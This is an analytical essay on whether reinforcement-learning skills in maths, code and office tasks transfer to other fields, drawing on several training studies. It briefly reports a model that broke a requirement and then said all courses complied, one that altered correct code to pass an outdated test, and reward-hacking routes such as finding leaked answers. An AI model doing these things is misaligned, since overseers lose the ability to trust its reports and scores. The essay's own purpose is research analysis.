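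Such averages depend heavily on a few unusual models. One 7-billion-parameter coding model started at 0.5% on a basic programming test and reached 76.8% after reinforcement learning. The base model could probably already program but failed to give answers in a form the test accepted. Its equally large improvement in school arithmetic may have the same cause, so it is poor evidence that coding practice teaches arithmetic.

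Hu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that training on one subject helps with others that use a similar mix of reasoning steps. They had one language model solve 1,470 test questions and another label each step of its reasoning, using categories such as planning, setting up, calculating and checking. Maths and code solutions had the most similar mix of steps, while code solutions and knowledge-heavy answers had the least similar. This fits the gains within the technical subjects. It fits less well with the finding that maths training didn't help with law and medicine, because maths solutions were nearly as similar to knowledge-heavy answers as to code solutions.

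### Calculating the share that transfer delivers

Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small 1.5-billion-parameter model, to remove the effect of differences in how models were trained. Each copy trained on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The table gives the change in each copy's score, in percentage points, as an unweighted average over the tests in each group.

| Training domain | Change on maths tests | Change on code tests | Change on knowledge-heavy tests |
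|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Code | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Knowledge-heavy subjects | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

The numbers on the diagonal are the effects of direct practice, and those off it are transfer. To find the share of the direct gain that transfer delivers, divide a transfer figure by the diagonal figure in the same column:

transfer share = (target score after training on the source − base score) ÷ (target score after training on the target − base score)

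For maths tests, practising knowledge-heavy subjects delivered 1.7 ÷ 2.9, or about 59% of what practising maths delivered. Practising code delivered a negative share.

The other two columns show how easily the calculation can fail. In the code column, maths training appears to have improved coding over four times as much as coding practice did, which is hard to believe. Code training raised the score on one large test from 11.2% to 25.3% but lowered the HumanEval score from 65.2% to 53.0%, and these changes nearly cancel in a simple average. Hu and colleagues instead weight each test by its number of questions, and find a statistically significant gain from direct practice. When the gain from direct practice is close to zero, small choices such as how to average the tests can change the share several times over.

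The share is meaningless in the knowledge-heavy column, because direct practice made the model worse. This also weakens the headline finding about law and medicine. Maths practice didn't help there, but neither did practice on 40,000 questions supposedly from the same domain, even though the model's scores on those questions rose steadily. The training questions may have had little in common with the tests. The model may also have been too small to know the necessary facts, since it began with 26% on the medical exam questions, about what it would get by guessing among four answers. Whatever the reason, this training could barely improve scores on these tests, so they were a poor way to detect transfer.

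The Qwen runs by Cheng, Huang and colleagues give a better example. They trained one copy on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. On LiveCodeBench, the base model scored 29.4%, the maths copy 35.3% and the maths-and-code copy 36.7%. The transfer share is therefore (35.3 − 29.4) ÷ (36.7 − 29.4), or 81%. On CodeContests, which consists of competition problems, the corresponding scores were 21.0%, 23.6% and 30.2%, so the share was 28%.

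So for one model and one pair of domains, training in one domain could produce most of the gain that direct practice in the other produced, or about a quarter of it, depending on the test. The CodeContests questions came from the same collection as the coding practice problems, which probably made direct practice look especially good on that test. Both shares would probably shrink if the comparison copy had practised on 50,000 coding problems instead of 5,000, because direct practice would then have produced a larger gain.

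The 81% figure compares transfer with what one short training run achieves, so it doesn't estimate how much of the generality gap would close by itself. Both Qwen copies still failed more than 60% of the LiveCodeBench problems. Matching a top expert could take far more direct practice than any of these experiments included, and the transfer share might be much lower at that level.

Surprisingly, the copy that received the extra coding problems did better at maths, scoring 46.2% on AIME 2024 against 33.1% for the copy that practised only maths. This is a single pair of training runs, but it suggests that a little variety can improve even the skill that the rest of the training targeted.

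### Teaching general skills or drawing out stored ones

These results could be explained in two ways. One is that solving thousands of maths problems through reinforcement learning teaches a model general reasoning skills that would be useful in almost any field, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking intermediate results and abandoning an approach that has stalled. The other, often called elicitation, is that the model already learned these skills in pretraining, and reinforcement learning makes it use them more reliably.

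Some evidence favours elicitation. Cheng, Hao and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models improved at maths even when training rewarded them at random or for wrong answers. In another experiment, training on a single example was enough to produce an improvement. A model can't learn mathematics from random rewards, so the ability must already have been there. These effects are strong in Qwen models but much weaker in other families, and all four studies discussed here focus mainly on Qwen.

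Repeated sampling offers a further test. Pass@N is the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If training only draws out what the model could already do, the base model should catch up when it gets enough tries. On AIME 2024, Cheng, Huang and colleagues' maths training raised Qwen's success at the first attempt from 15.7% to 33.5%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained model was ahead, at 90.0% against 83.3%. (The competition has 30 problems, so that lead amounts to two of them, and on the 2025 competition the trained model stayed ahead.)

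Results on other tasks support the view that training can add to what a base model can do. On BoxNet, a puzzle task that the base model rarely solved, maths training raised the 1,024-attempt score from 34% to 51%. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also found a lasting improvement on Zebra Puzzle, but their models had practised logic puzzles directly. Their result is evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a skill, but it doesn't show that the skill is general. BoxNet is more relevant because the training contained only maths.

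Cheng, Huang and colleagues argue that even the BoxNet result needs no new abilities. Suppose a model has a fixed library of strategies, and training changes only how often it picks each one. They prove that under simplifying assumptions, training leads the model to keep the strategies that worked most widely on similar training problems and drop the rest, without changing the relative odds among those it keeps. The chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new problem is then

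P(works after training) = P(favoured and works) ÷ P(favoured)

where both probabilities on the right are the base model's.

For example, a model facing a contract dispute might work through the possibilities one by one 50% of the time, translate the dispute into equations 30% of the time, and compare it with past disputes 20% of the time. If maths training eliminates the third approach and leaves the ratio of the first two unchanged, the model will then use them 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8) and 37.5% of the time. If only working through the possibilities solves the dispute, the model's success rate rises from 50% to 62.5% without any training on contracts, but if only comparison with past disputes solves it, the success rate falls from 20% to zero.

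This explains how identical training could help one task and harm another, or help Qwen and harm Gemma. It also explains gains in repeated sampling, since a strategy that the base model almost never tried can become common. To see whether real models behave like this, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared answers to 240 questions before and after maths training, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16. Sixteen samples are too few to tell whether those approaches were new or had just been rare before training. The theory can't be used to decide this either, because it assumes that the library never grows.

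### What each reading predicts for an AI trained on AI research

If reinforcement learning teaches general reasoning, an AI that trains mainly on AI research should also improve at most other things, including subjects with little written about them. A superintelligent AI researcher would then be much closer to superhuman in other fields than a merely superhuman one would be. The forecast of a small generality gap depends on this kind of transfer.

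If training on maths and code mostly elicits abilities the model already has, its performance in other fields would improve early, then level off once it was making good use of what it had read. Its breadth would come from pretraining, and it would be weak in fields where little of the skill has been written down, such as how an experienced negotiator interprets a pause. Further research training would add little in those fields. It is also unclear how elicitation alone could take a model far beyond the best human experts, since most of what it has read was written by people at or below that level.

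The strategy account gives a more specific prediction. AI researchers make progress by guessing, running a quick, inexpensive test and trying again many times. Those habits should also work well in chip design or software security, where tests are similarly quick and inexpensive. They could do harm in diplomacy, where an experiment on an ally may be impossible to undo.

On balance, the experiments suggest that training on maths and code teaches some general reasoning, but draws out abilities the model already had more than it teaches new ones. Models do improve in fields far from maths and code, but unevenly, and most readily where the base model already had relevant knowledge. The clearest cases of a model learning a new skill mostly involve practising that skill directly. But the experiments used short periods of training on short problems, which may be too little for general habits to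 develop.

### From exam questions to frontier systems

The largest model any of the four teams examined has 32 billion parameters, and the cleanest three-way comparison used one with 1.5 billion. Bigger models might show more transfer, since they contain more knowledge. Hu and colleagues saw no clear trend with size, but the models they compared often differed in more than size. For instance, their two finance models were built on base models from different companies. Cheng, Hao and colleagues changed only the size and found slightly broader transfer in the larger model. Neither result supports extrapolating to a system many times larger.

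The tests are also a narrow sample of reasoning. Nearly all have a question that fits on a page and an answer that a program can mark. The model never has to choose which question is worth asking, work for a week, or deal with a person who wants something different. A transfer share from AIME to LiveCodeBench is therefore weak evidence about research taste or coordination, and experiments on long tasks need to be considered separately.

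Pretraining data can include public test questions. A model that has memorised an answer may still fail to give it until some unrelated training makes it reply more carefully, and its higher score will then look like transfer. Teams can remove test questions from their own training sets, as Hu and colleagues did, but not from a base model that someone else has trained. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that a weak model sometimes matched the official answers in their problem sets more often than a much stronger one did. In these cases the official answer was often wrong, and they suspect that the weak model had memorised it.

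Calling a domain "unseen" can exaggerate how much it differs from the domains a model was trained on. Huan and colleagues count programming and graduate science as domains outside maths, but both use a lot of maths. The table questions used by Cheng, Hao and colleagues often require arithmetic, and the same program marks them and the maths questions. Improvement on such tests is transfer, but between domains that are more alike than AI research and running a school.

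AI companies train their best models on a mix of many kinds of problems, as Cheng, Hao and colleagues did with good results, so the losses from single-domain training are probably worse than anything a careful company would accept in a product. The experiments do show that training on checkable problems doesn't automatically improve all other reasoning, but we can't use them to estimate what share of the gains would transfer to other reasoning in a frontier model. Even within one small model, Cheng, Huang and colleagues could predict maths scores well when they nearly doubled the computing power spent on training, but their predictions for coding and planning were less reliable.

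A company with a frontier model could get a more relevant number by running the experiment itself. It would train one copy only on AI research tasks and another, with equal computing power, on a field such as contract negotiation. Experienced negotiators would then judge both copies without knowing which was which. If the share stayed near one after much longer training of both copies, that would be strong evidence that the generality gap is small. A share near one after a brief run would be weaker evidence, because elicitation would also produce that result.

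## Checking whether long-task skills carry over between kinds of work

The maths and code experiments used problems that a model can solve in a single answer, but Lifland's first argument for transfer is about much longer work. He expects an AI that can complete many different research projects to have learned agency skills that are useful in almost any profession. Part of this argument can now be tested, because researchers have begun to train models on long tasks of one kind and evaluate them on another.

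### What a long project requires

On AXRP, Lifland says reliably noticing and correcting mistakes may be one of the biggest parts of long-horizon agency. He also lists breaking a problem down, judging whether the work is progressing, and switching approach when it isn't. The training experiments suggest two more skills, keeping track of requirements and testing one's own work.

A manager moving a medical clinic to a new building needs all of these skills. She plans backwards from opening day. For two months she remembers that the vaccines must stay cold throughout the move. She calls the new phone number herself instead of taking the installer's word that it works. When a delivery is late, she notices that the safety inspection can't go ahead, and she recovers by booking a later one and sending that week's patients elsewhere. An AI researcher running a month-long experiment does similar things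 with datasets and computing time.

Simple arithmetic shows how much a general improvement in these skills could achieve. Suppose a project has 100 steps, a worker makes a serious error on 2% of them, and any error left uncorrected ruins the project. If the worker catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors, then

P(success) = [1 − 0.02 × (1 − *c*)]^100

A worker who never catches an error succeeds on about 13% of projects, while one with the same knowledge of the subject who catches 90% of errors succeeds on about 82%. Lifland has a related intuition that going from tasks that take a person 100 years to tasks that take 500 years requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to five, because better agency improves many steps of a long task at once. He admits he has had trouble stating this in a formally sound way.

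But *c* can differ between fields. Someone who doesn't know how cold vaccines must be kept won't notice that the fridge is too warm. An AI that catches 90% of its errors in code but only 30% in contract negotiation would, on the same assumptions, succeed in about 24% of negotiations. So how well long-task skills carry over depends a lot on how much of catching errors is a general habit and how much is knowledge of the field.

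### Practising on code, then building whole systems

The largest model in these experiments is Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has a trillion parameters, about 30 times as many as the largest model in the maths and code studies. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained it on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of them, the model had to change existing software. In the other 700, it worked at a command line to produce a file or a working program. All three researchers work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, and the tasks came from Surge's own collections.

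Hidden tests checked whether the model had done what the task asked. When it changed existing software, other tests, drawn partly from the software's own test suite, checked that the old features still worked. For these tasks, the reward was

*R* = share of requested checks passed, if all tests of existing behaviour still pass; otherwise 0

An attempt that passed three of 12 requested checks scored 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but broke one of 100 existing tests scored 0. Partial credit matters on hard tasks because, in this kind of training, the model learns from differences in score between attempts at the same task. With pass-or-fail scoring, a model with a 10% chance of full success on each attempt would get the same score on all eight attempts about 43% of the time, and would learn nothing from them.

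After about one pass through the tasks, the researchers tested the model on six outside benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix problems in existing software | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | Add original features to existing software | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 |
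| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks, including security and scientific computing | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder and longer command-line tasks | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | Build complete systems | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

A combined improvement this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, counting the two overlapping Terminal-Bench versions as one benchmark. Four of the benchmarks came out after Surge had collected its training tasks, so Surge can't have copied the tasks from them. The gains also held on the two benchmarks where the researchers used an unfamiliar harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

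SWE-Marathon is the most relevant to Lifland's argument, because experts estimate that some of its projects would take a person up to 400 hours, and the training included nothing that long. Its result is also the least certain. The model went from solving one of the 20 projects to solving five, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of three percentage points to a gain of 42.

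Mehta and colleagues then compared the model's work before and after training on tasks that only the trained version solved. They found four recurring failures in the earlier work:

- Lost requirements. On a task with 20 requirements, the untrained model put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. Everything else worked.
- Narrow testing. It wrote tests only for the cases that its own code already handled, and missed another form that the instructions also asked for.
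- Silent regressions. Told to stop a website's pages from jumping as they loaded without changing what visitors saw, it deleted two components.
- Weak ground truth. It decided that a two-dimensional physics problem was really one-dimensional, then checked its solution against data built on the same assumption.

The trained model avoided these failures on the same tasks. In one case it had to write a program to decompress files but had no compressed files to test it on, so it first wrote a compressor to make some. No training task involved compressors, so the model couldn't have memorised this solution. That is good reason to think it had learned a habit of finding independent evidence.

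The untrained model was usually close to success on DeepSWE. Its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Mehta and colleagues conclude that training mainly taught the model how to finish work, since it already had most of the knowledge it needed. That fits Lifland's argument, but it also limits the result, because getting better at finishing helps much less in a field where the model is far from succeeding. The experiment also included only software work, so it showed transfer to new tools, new tasks and perhaps longer projects within one profession.

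### Practising on office work, then fixing software

A second Surge experiment tested whether training on one profession's work improves performance in another. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 office tasks. In a typical task, the model might have to review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which contracts to renew. To do this, it would need to find the contracts, compare prices on different billing schedules and check who uses each product. The researchers mapped one completed task and counted 53 separate goals, nested up to ten levels deep.

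None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports more results from what appears to be the same training run. The two papers should count as one experiment, because the model, the 363 tasks and the scores they both report all match.

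| Test | What it covers | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | The same kind of work as the training | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks using many software tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service conversations | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions correctly | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing problems in existing software | 20.5 | 26.3 |
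| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line tasks | 44.9 | 47.7 |

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, so the rise of 5.8 points is a net gain of about 42. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. That imbalance is much larger than luck on individual tasks would usually produce. The team did only one training run, so it is unclear whether a second would give the same result.

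This gain doesn't show that office work teaches programming better than programming does, even though Kimi gained only 4.7 points on the same benchmark from 1,700 coding tasks. Kimi started at 60.1% and Qwen at 20.5%, so Qwen had many more easy problems left to solve. Calculating a transfer share would require a second copy of Qwen trained on an equal amount of software engineering, which Ritchie and colleagues did not have.

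The researchers did examine what had changed in the model's work. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, traced where each failed attempt had first gone wrong, and the researchers checked its reports against the records. They grouped the differences into four skills: choosing the right immediate goal, building an accurate picture of the situation, keeping track of the original requirements, and verifying the result.

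Each difference appeared in both kinds of work. For example, one office task was to make a course schedule with only second-year courses. The original model noted this rule, broke it while fixing an overloaded semester, and then reported that every course complied. On a programming task, it wrote correct code, but when an outdated test that expected the old behaviour failed, it changed the code to pass the test. In both cases the model understood a requirement but violated it while fixing a local problem.

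The clearest measured change was that the trained model ran a formal test in 73.3% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, compared with 37.5% for the original model. It also added about a quarter as many lines of code per attempt and spent less effort rereading the same material. Nobody had rewarded it for running software tests, so it had apparently carried over a habit of checking its work from spreadsheets to code.

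### Other explanations for the office result

Before the reinforcement learning began, Qwen learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts at the office tasks by Kimi K2.6, a more capable model. Without this step, Qwen solved too few of the tasks to learn much. Qwen might have copied Kimi's habits of planning and checking its work instead of discovering them through practice. This distinction matters for the generality gap because a superhuman AI researcher would have no better researcher to imitate. Mehta and colleagues didn't design the experiment to separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning.

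The reward also encouraged effort. An attempt that met fewer than half of a task's criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for making at least six tool calls, using several different tools and finishing normally. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model trying harder, which would help with almost any long task but wouldn't show better judgement. Extra effort could explain part of the jump from zero to 16.5% on Toolathlon's office tasks in an earlier evaluation, but it less easily explains why the model chose better goals or stopped following outdated tests.

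The training tasks also included some use of terminals, the text interfaces that programmers work in. Using a terminal is very different from repairing a large codebase, but it isn't purely clerical work.

Surge has a business interest in showing that a few hundred well-made tasks can improve a model at many things. The companies that run the outside benchmarks have no obvious stake in Surge's result, and the researchers are open about most of these weaknesses. Still, Surge ran all the training behind the three papers, so a repeat of the office experiment by an outside team would add more evidence than a fourth paper from Surge.

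### Task pressures

Mehta and colleagues explain the transfer by what they call task pressure, the way a task forces a model to form a goal, keep track of a situation, hold on to a requirement or verify a result. Tasks on different subjects can exert the same pressure. For example, moving a payroll to a new provider and replacing an old component in a program both require changing one thing without disturbing what depends on it. A collection of tasks from 20 professions might therefore exert only one or two kinds of pressure.

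If this is right, practice in AI research should help in another profession to the extent that both make the same demands. That would support the forecast for audits, engineering projects and much legal work, which, like AI research, involve long chains of dependent steps, scattered evidence and conclusions that need checking. Negotiation is a harder case, because AI research offers little practice against an opponent.

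The idea is still a hypothesis. The team identified pressures by reading the model's work, but never trained one copy on tasks with a given pressure and another on tasks without it. The closest evidence Ritchie and colleagues cite is a study of four training environments by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which richer observations and longer sequences of actions were associated with better performance in other domains. Of these two factors, the study deliberately varied only the richness of the observations.

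When the Surge team continued training for a second and third pass through the same 363 office tasks, the model's performance stopped improving and then got worse, and its behaviour became less varied. A company that trains a model heavily on AI research could run into the same problem if the tasks are too much alike.

### From code to other work

The forecast requires transfer from AI research to other professions, but the office experiment tested transfer in roughly the opposite direction. This could matter a great deal, because office work covers many activities, including some that programmers do, and the model had already learned a lot about programming in pretraining. AI research is narrower, and models learn less about negotiation or social work in pretraining than they do about programming.

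Results conflict on whether training on code improves performance on other kinds of tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that reinforcement learning on only code and search tasks brought no improvement on three benchmarks of general tool use, including Tau2Bench. Training on invented tasks of a more general kind brought substantial gains. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Xiaomi, reports that large-scale training on coding tasks improved performance on other long tasks, maths and general reasoning. However, Xiaomi's wider set of training environments also included general tool use, which may account for some of the improvement.

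Practice with general tools seems to improve coding a little. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, a stage of general tool practice raised scores from 74.0% to 83.8% on retail customer service and from 71.2% to 73.4% on LiveCodeBench. So the evidence that varied practice helps with coding is more consistent than the evidence that coding practice helps with other work.

Results from small models are more pessimistic. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments at a time: a shopping website, question answering with a search engine, household chores described in text, a simple grid world, and crafting items in the game Minecraft. Averaged over the five environments, training in an environment raised the larger model's score there by 41 points, while training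 in one of the others raised it by 3.4 points, a transfer share of about 8%. Training in the grid world lowered the shopping score from 28.6% to 10.3%.

Xi and colleagues link weak transfer to differences between environments in the knowledge they require and in how the model observes and acts. A small model may spend much of its training learning which commands work. Kimi's large gains with unfamiliar harnesses suggest that a bigger model has less trouble learning them, so the share for a frontier system is probably higher than 8%, though no experiment has measured it yet.

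All of these tasks take place on a computer, and a program can score them. This affects the skill itself as well as its measurement. The Qwen model's most visible new behavior was running tests, which works because software has tests to run. A diplomat has no equivalent test for a draft treaty. She can ask colleagues to criticize the draft, but their objections are only as good as their understanding of the other government.

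*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes this difference in current systems. On software tasks with easy checks, a model can keep trying, and an occasional bad decision rarely does lasting damage because a later test exposes it. On many other tasks, weak judgement and trouble recognising their own mistakes hold models back. In the earlier arithmetic, tests raise *c* for software, and a model loses most of those tests when it moves to other kinds of work.

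### Integrated skill and narrow heuristics

Ryan Greenblatt draws a distinction that matters for whether a superhuman skill could be redirected to other work. Suppose an AI becomes far better than any person at writing kernels. One possibility is that training has in effect attached a narrow tool to the model, made up of many heuristics that work for kernels. The model can use these heuristics but can't apply what it learned to anything else. In that case, a company could move the skill into a much weaker model without losing it.

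The other possibility is that the skill is integrated, meaning that the AI writes excellent kernels by combining general ability, knowledge of chips, and strategies that sometimes work in other fields. It could then apply most of this to a very different job with very little practice. A weaker model trained to imitate it would have to become quite capable in general to write equally good kernels.

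Greenblatt thought that frontier models were much closer to the narrow case for most skills, especially those they had been heavily trained on. He expected them to move towards integration as they improved, and to be much closer to it by the time they could automate virtually all cognitive work. Even then, he thought they would probably integrate their skills somewhat less well than people do and make up for it with speed, memory and knowledge. His prediction still applies, but his description of frontier models is out of date because he wrote it when OpenAI's o3 was a leading model.

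A reader challenged the evidence for that trend because people outside OpenAI didn't know what o3 had trained on, so they couldn't be sure that its performance on a surprising task was transfer. The thread's example was GeoGuessr, a game where players work out where a photograph was taken. o3 was remarkably good at it, but Greenblatt himself guessed that OpenAI had trained on the game, since photographs with recorded locations make it easy to score. The Surge experiments partly avoid this problem because the researchers know what they added to the model, even if they can't inspect its pretraining data.

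The model that wrote a compressor to test its decompressor looks more like a case of integrated skill, because it applied a general strategy to a problem it hadn't practised. But competent people remember requirements and check their work every day. An AI could learn these habits in a general form and still be superhuman at AI research because of thousands of narrow facts it knows about which training methods work at which scale. The habits would carry over to hospital management, but the knowledge that made it superhuman would not.

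An AI that was only good at programming would still be useful in other fields. It could write a program to plan a hospital's staffing even if it knew little about managing nurses. That makes coding a better starting point than most narrow skills, though someone has to turn the problem into one a program can solve, which is often the hard part.

### Transfer or general ability

If a chess champion becomes a good tax adviser after a year's study, chess may have taught her concentration and planning. Or she may be very intelligent, and would have learned tax just as fast without playing chess. Observers who see only that she is good at both can't tell which explanation is right.

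The same problem affects comparisons between AI models. A model that leads at coding often does well in other fields too, but larger or better pretraining could have improved everything at once. The Surge experiments avoid the simplest version of this problem by comparing each model before and after training. Training on office tasks did change how Qwen wrote software, but it may have done so by getting the model to use more of the general ability it already had, much as maths practice seems to draw out existing reasoning skills.

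Whether long-task skills carry over to other kinds of work matters most for the forecast if a company reaches a superhuman AI researcher by giving an existing model an enormous amount of research practice. Once that practice had brought out the abilities the model already had, any further improvement in other fields would have to come from skills the practice taught.

### Testing the claim directly

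A company could test Lifland's argument directly by extending the blind comparison between a copy trained on AI research and one trained on contract negotiation. The research copy would train only on long projects in which it chose the experiments. The test assignments would also be long. Besides contract negotiation, they would include planning a hospital's winter staffing and preparing a case for an employment tribunal, and the research copy would be compared with a copy trained directly on each kind of work.

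Two more copies of the same model would serve as controls. One would get no extra training, and the other would practise short AI research tasks, such as fixing single bugs, using the same total computing power as the copy trained on long projects. If training on long projects builds general agency, that copy should beat the one trained on short tasks on the distant assignments, even though both studied the same subject. To avoid the ambiguities of the office experiment, the researchers would use no demonstrations from another model, give no points for effort alone, and repeat the training several times.

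The graders should also record why each assignment failed. If Lifland's first argument is right, the trained model should forget fewer requirements and leave fewer results unchecked in every profession, and most of its remaining failures should come from gaps in specialist knowledge. For example, if it keeps better track of a negotiation but still can't tell that the other side is bluffing, its agency has transferred to negotiation without making it a more skilled negotiator.

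Greenblatt's distinction adds a measurement of learning speed. Let *N*(base) be the number of practice cases that the untrained copy needs to reach a fixed standard in the new profession, and *N*(research) the number that the research-trained copy needs. Then

practice saved = 1 − *N*(research) ÷ *N*(base)

If the untrained copy needs 400 practice negotiations and the research-trained copy needs 100, research training has cut the practice needed by 75%. A model with integrated skill might negotiate no better than the untrained copy at first and still avoid most of the practice. If the reduction were close to zero in every profession unlike research, an AI could become superhuman at research and still need nearly full training for each new job.

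## Judging what purpose-built training environments can add

If a superhuman AI researcher still needs training for each new job, somebody has to build that training. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the AI will generalise more easily if it trains in environments designed to teach general skills. If a modest set of environments can teach lessons that carry over to almost every field, finding that set would close the generality gap quickly. Otherwise, a company has to build separate environments for claims handling, hospital rosters, trade law and every other field. This is mostly a production problem, and the pace of the work depends on what each environment costs, how many each field needs and who can make them.

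### Building an environment for insurance claims

For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that sell environments to them. They call the verifier a grader. They say a single environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, might support hundreds of tasks, like making a table of revenue by region.

Much of the material for software training environments already exists, including the hard part, which is the tests programmers wrote for their own code. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes an automated pipeline, SWE-rebench, that starts from about 450,000 proposed changes to open-source programs. It keeps a change as a task only if at least one test failed before the change, all the failing tests pass afterwards, and nothing else breaks. About 21,000 tasks, fewer than one in 20, pass this and the other filters.

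Most professions have nothing like those tests, so building an environment for them takes more work. One example is handling home insurance claims for water damage, under a policy that covers a burst pipe but not a slow leak that the owner ignored. The builders first choose the tasks. They might ask experienced adjusters to write 500 claims. For each claim, the model would have to decide whether the policy covers the damage, set the payment and write to the customer. Kourabi and Patel report that AI companies already hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals for this kind of work.

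The model then needs tools and a starting state, such as a copy of the claims system, the policy, a plumber's report, repair quotes and a second model that plays the customer by email. Every attempt must begin from the same starting state, or an earlier attempt's payment will still be in the records. Even the routine step of copying software can go wrong. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many builders get an AI to throw together a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training.

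Part of the verifier is easy to write. A program can check that the payment equals the repair cost minus the deductible and that the letter went out on time. But it can't check whether the pipe burst or had dripped for months, and most of the money depends on that. If the builders use a real adjuster's decision as the correct answer, the model will learn her mistakes along with her judgement, and perhaps her employer's reluctance to pay. If they have another model grade the reasoning against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover, the trained model may learn to write reasoning that scores well even when it is wrong.

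Mechanize, a start-up that makes software tasks for AI developers, combines ordinary tests with grading by a model. It tells prospective employees that tests are reliable but make the instructions too prescriptive, while a model's grading is flexible but inconsistent. Training a superintelligence would require an even more capable verifier. To train an AI well beyond the best adjusters, the verifier would have to recognise decisions better than theirs. It couldn't do that by using their past decisions, and probably couldn't by using their rubrics either.

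Next, the builders look for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the job. On a coding task, a model might look up the solution online or read a later version of the program that already contains the fix. On an insurance task, it might find the adjuster's decision in a field that someone forgot to delete, or quote every clause in the policy to be sure of including the required one. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently treated resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

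The builders also set the difficulty so that some attempts succeed and others fail. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing a success, but a batch of eight has only a 15% chance. Hard tasks therefore take a lot of computing power, so the builders want claims that range from easy, such as an obvious burst pipe, to hard, such as three contradictory reports about one ceiling.

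After training, they test the model on claims it hasn't practised. More claims by the same writers would mostly show whether the model had learned their style. Claims under another insurer's policies would be a better test, especially in a blind comparison of the model's decisions with those of human adjusters.

### What makes practice carry over

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HYBRID-GYM*, tried to design exercises that would improve work they didn't include. They first classified what AI agents do when they fix reported problems, write tests and build software libraries. Roughly 70% of the actions were reasoning, exploring the code or writing the solution, none of which requires a fully installed copy of the program. So the researchers made four exercises that need very little setup:

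- find a function from a description and document it
- find the code behind a reported problem and add a comment with a plan to fix it
- find and mark everything that a given function calls
- rewrite a function after someone has deleted its contents.

Qwen2.5-Coder, an older open model with 32 billion parameters, then learned to imitate stronger models' successful attempts through supervised training, without reinforcement learning. The table compares the result with those from two collections that contain only problem-fixing tasks.

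| Training collection | Demonstrations | Fixing problems (% solved) | Writing tests (% solved) | Building libraries (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 20.6 | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| SWE-smith | 5,016 | 40.2 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| Hybrid-Gym | 4,470 | 32.4 | 16.9 | 13.5 |

Training on Hybrid-Gym, which doesn't include problem-fixing tasks, raised the problem-fixing score by 25.4 points. That is about 77% of the 33.2-point gain from practicing those tasks directly in SWE-smith. Training on Hybrid-Gym also led to better results at writing tests than training on SWE-smith or SWE-Gym, and SWE-Gym's narrower practice had made those results worse.

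Xie and colleagues then varied the exercises to find out what mattered. They measured the effects on 50 of the easier problem-fixing tasks. Each task is worth two percentage points, so only large differences are meaningful.

Output format had a surprisingly strong effect. In the function-finding exercise, the model normally wrote its plan into the code. When the researchers had it put the plan in a message instead, its performance at fixing problems collapsed. The original model often failed at editing files, so much of the exercise's value may have come from practice with the editor. This result may not apply to a frontier model, which can already edit files.

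Training also transferred better when it required exploration. Programming problems that fit in a single file transferred poorly, even when the researchers placed them inside a dummy project and gave the model the same tools. Writing documentation for a function in a real project worked better, although it's an easier task. More complex exercises were also more useful: simple renaming helped least, and searching a whole project for a function helped most.

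Longer demonstrations also seemed to help. Training on the longest quarter worked much better than training on the shortest quarter. Both sets had the same number of demonstrations, but longer ones have more steps to imitate, so some of the benefit may come from the extra material.

Five hundred demonstrations from 500 different projects helped the model more than the same number from seven projects. Practising on the 12 projects used in the test brought no special advantage, which suggests that the model was learning how to search code more than memorising particular programs.

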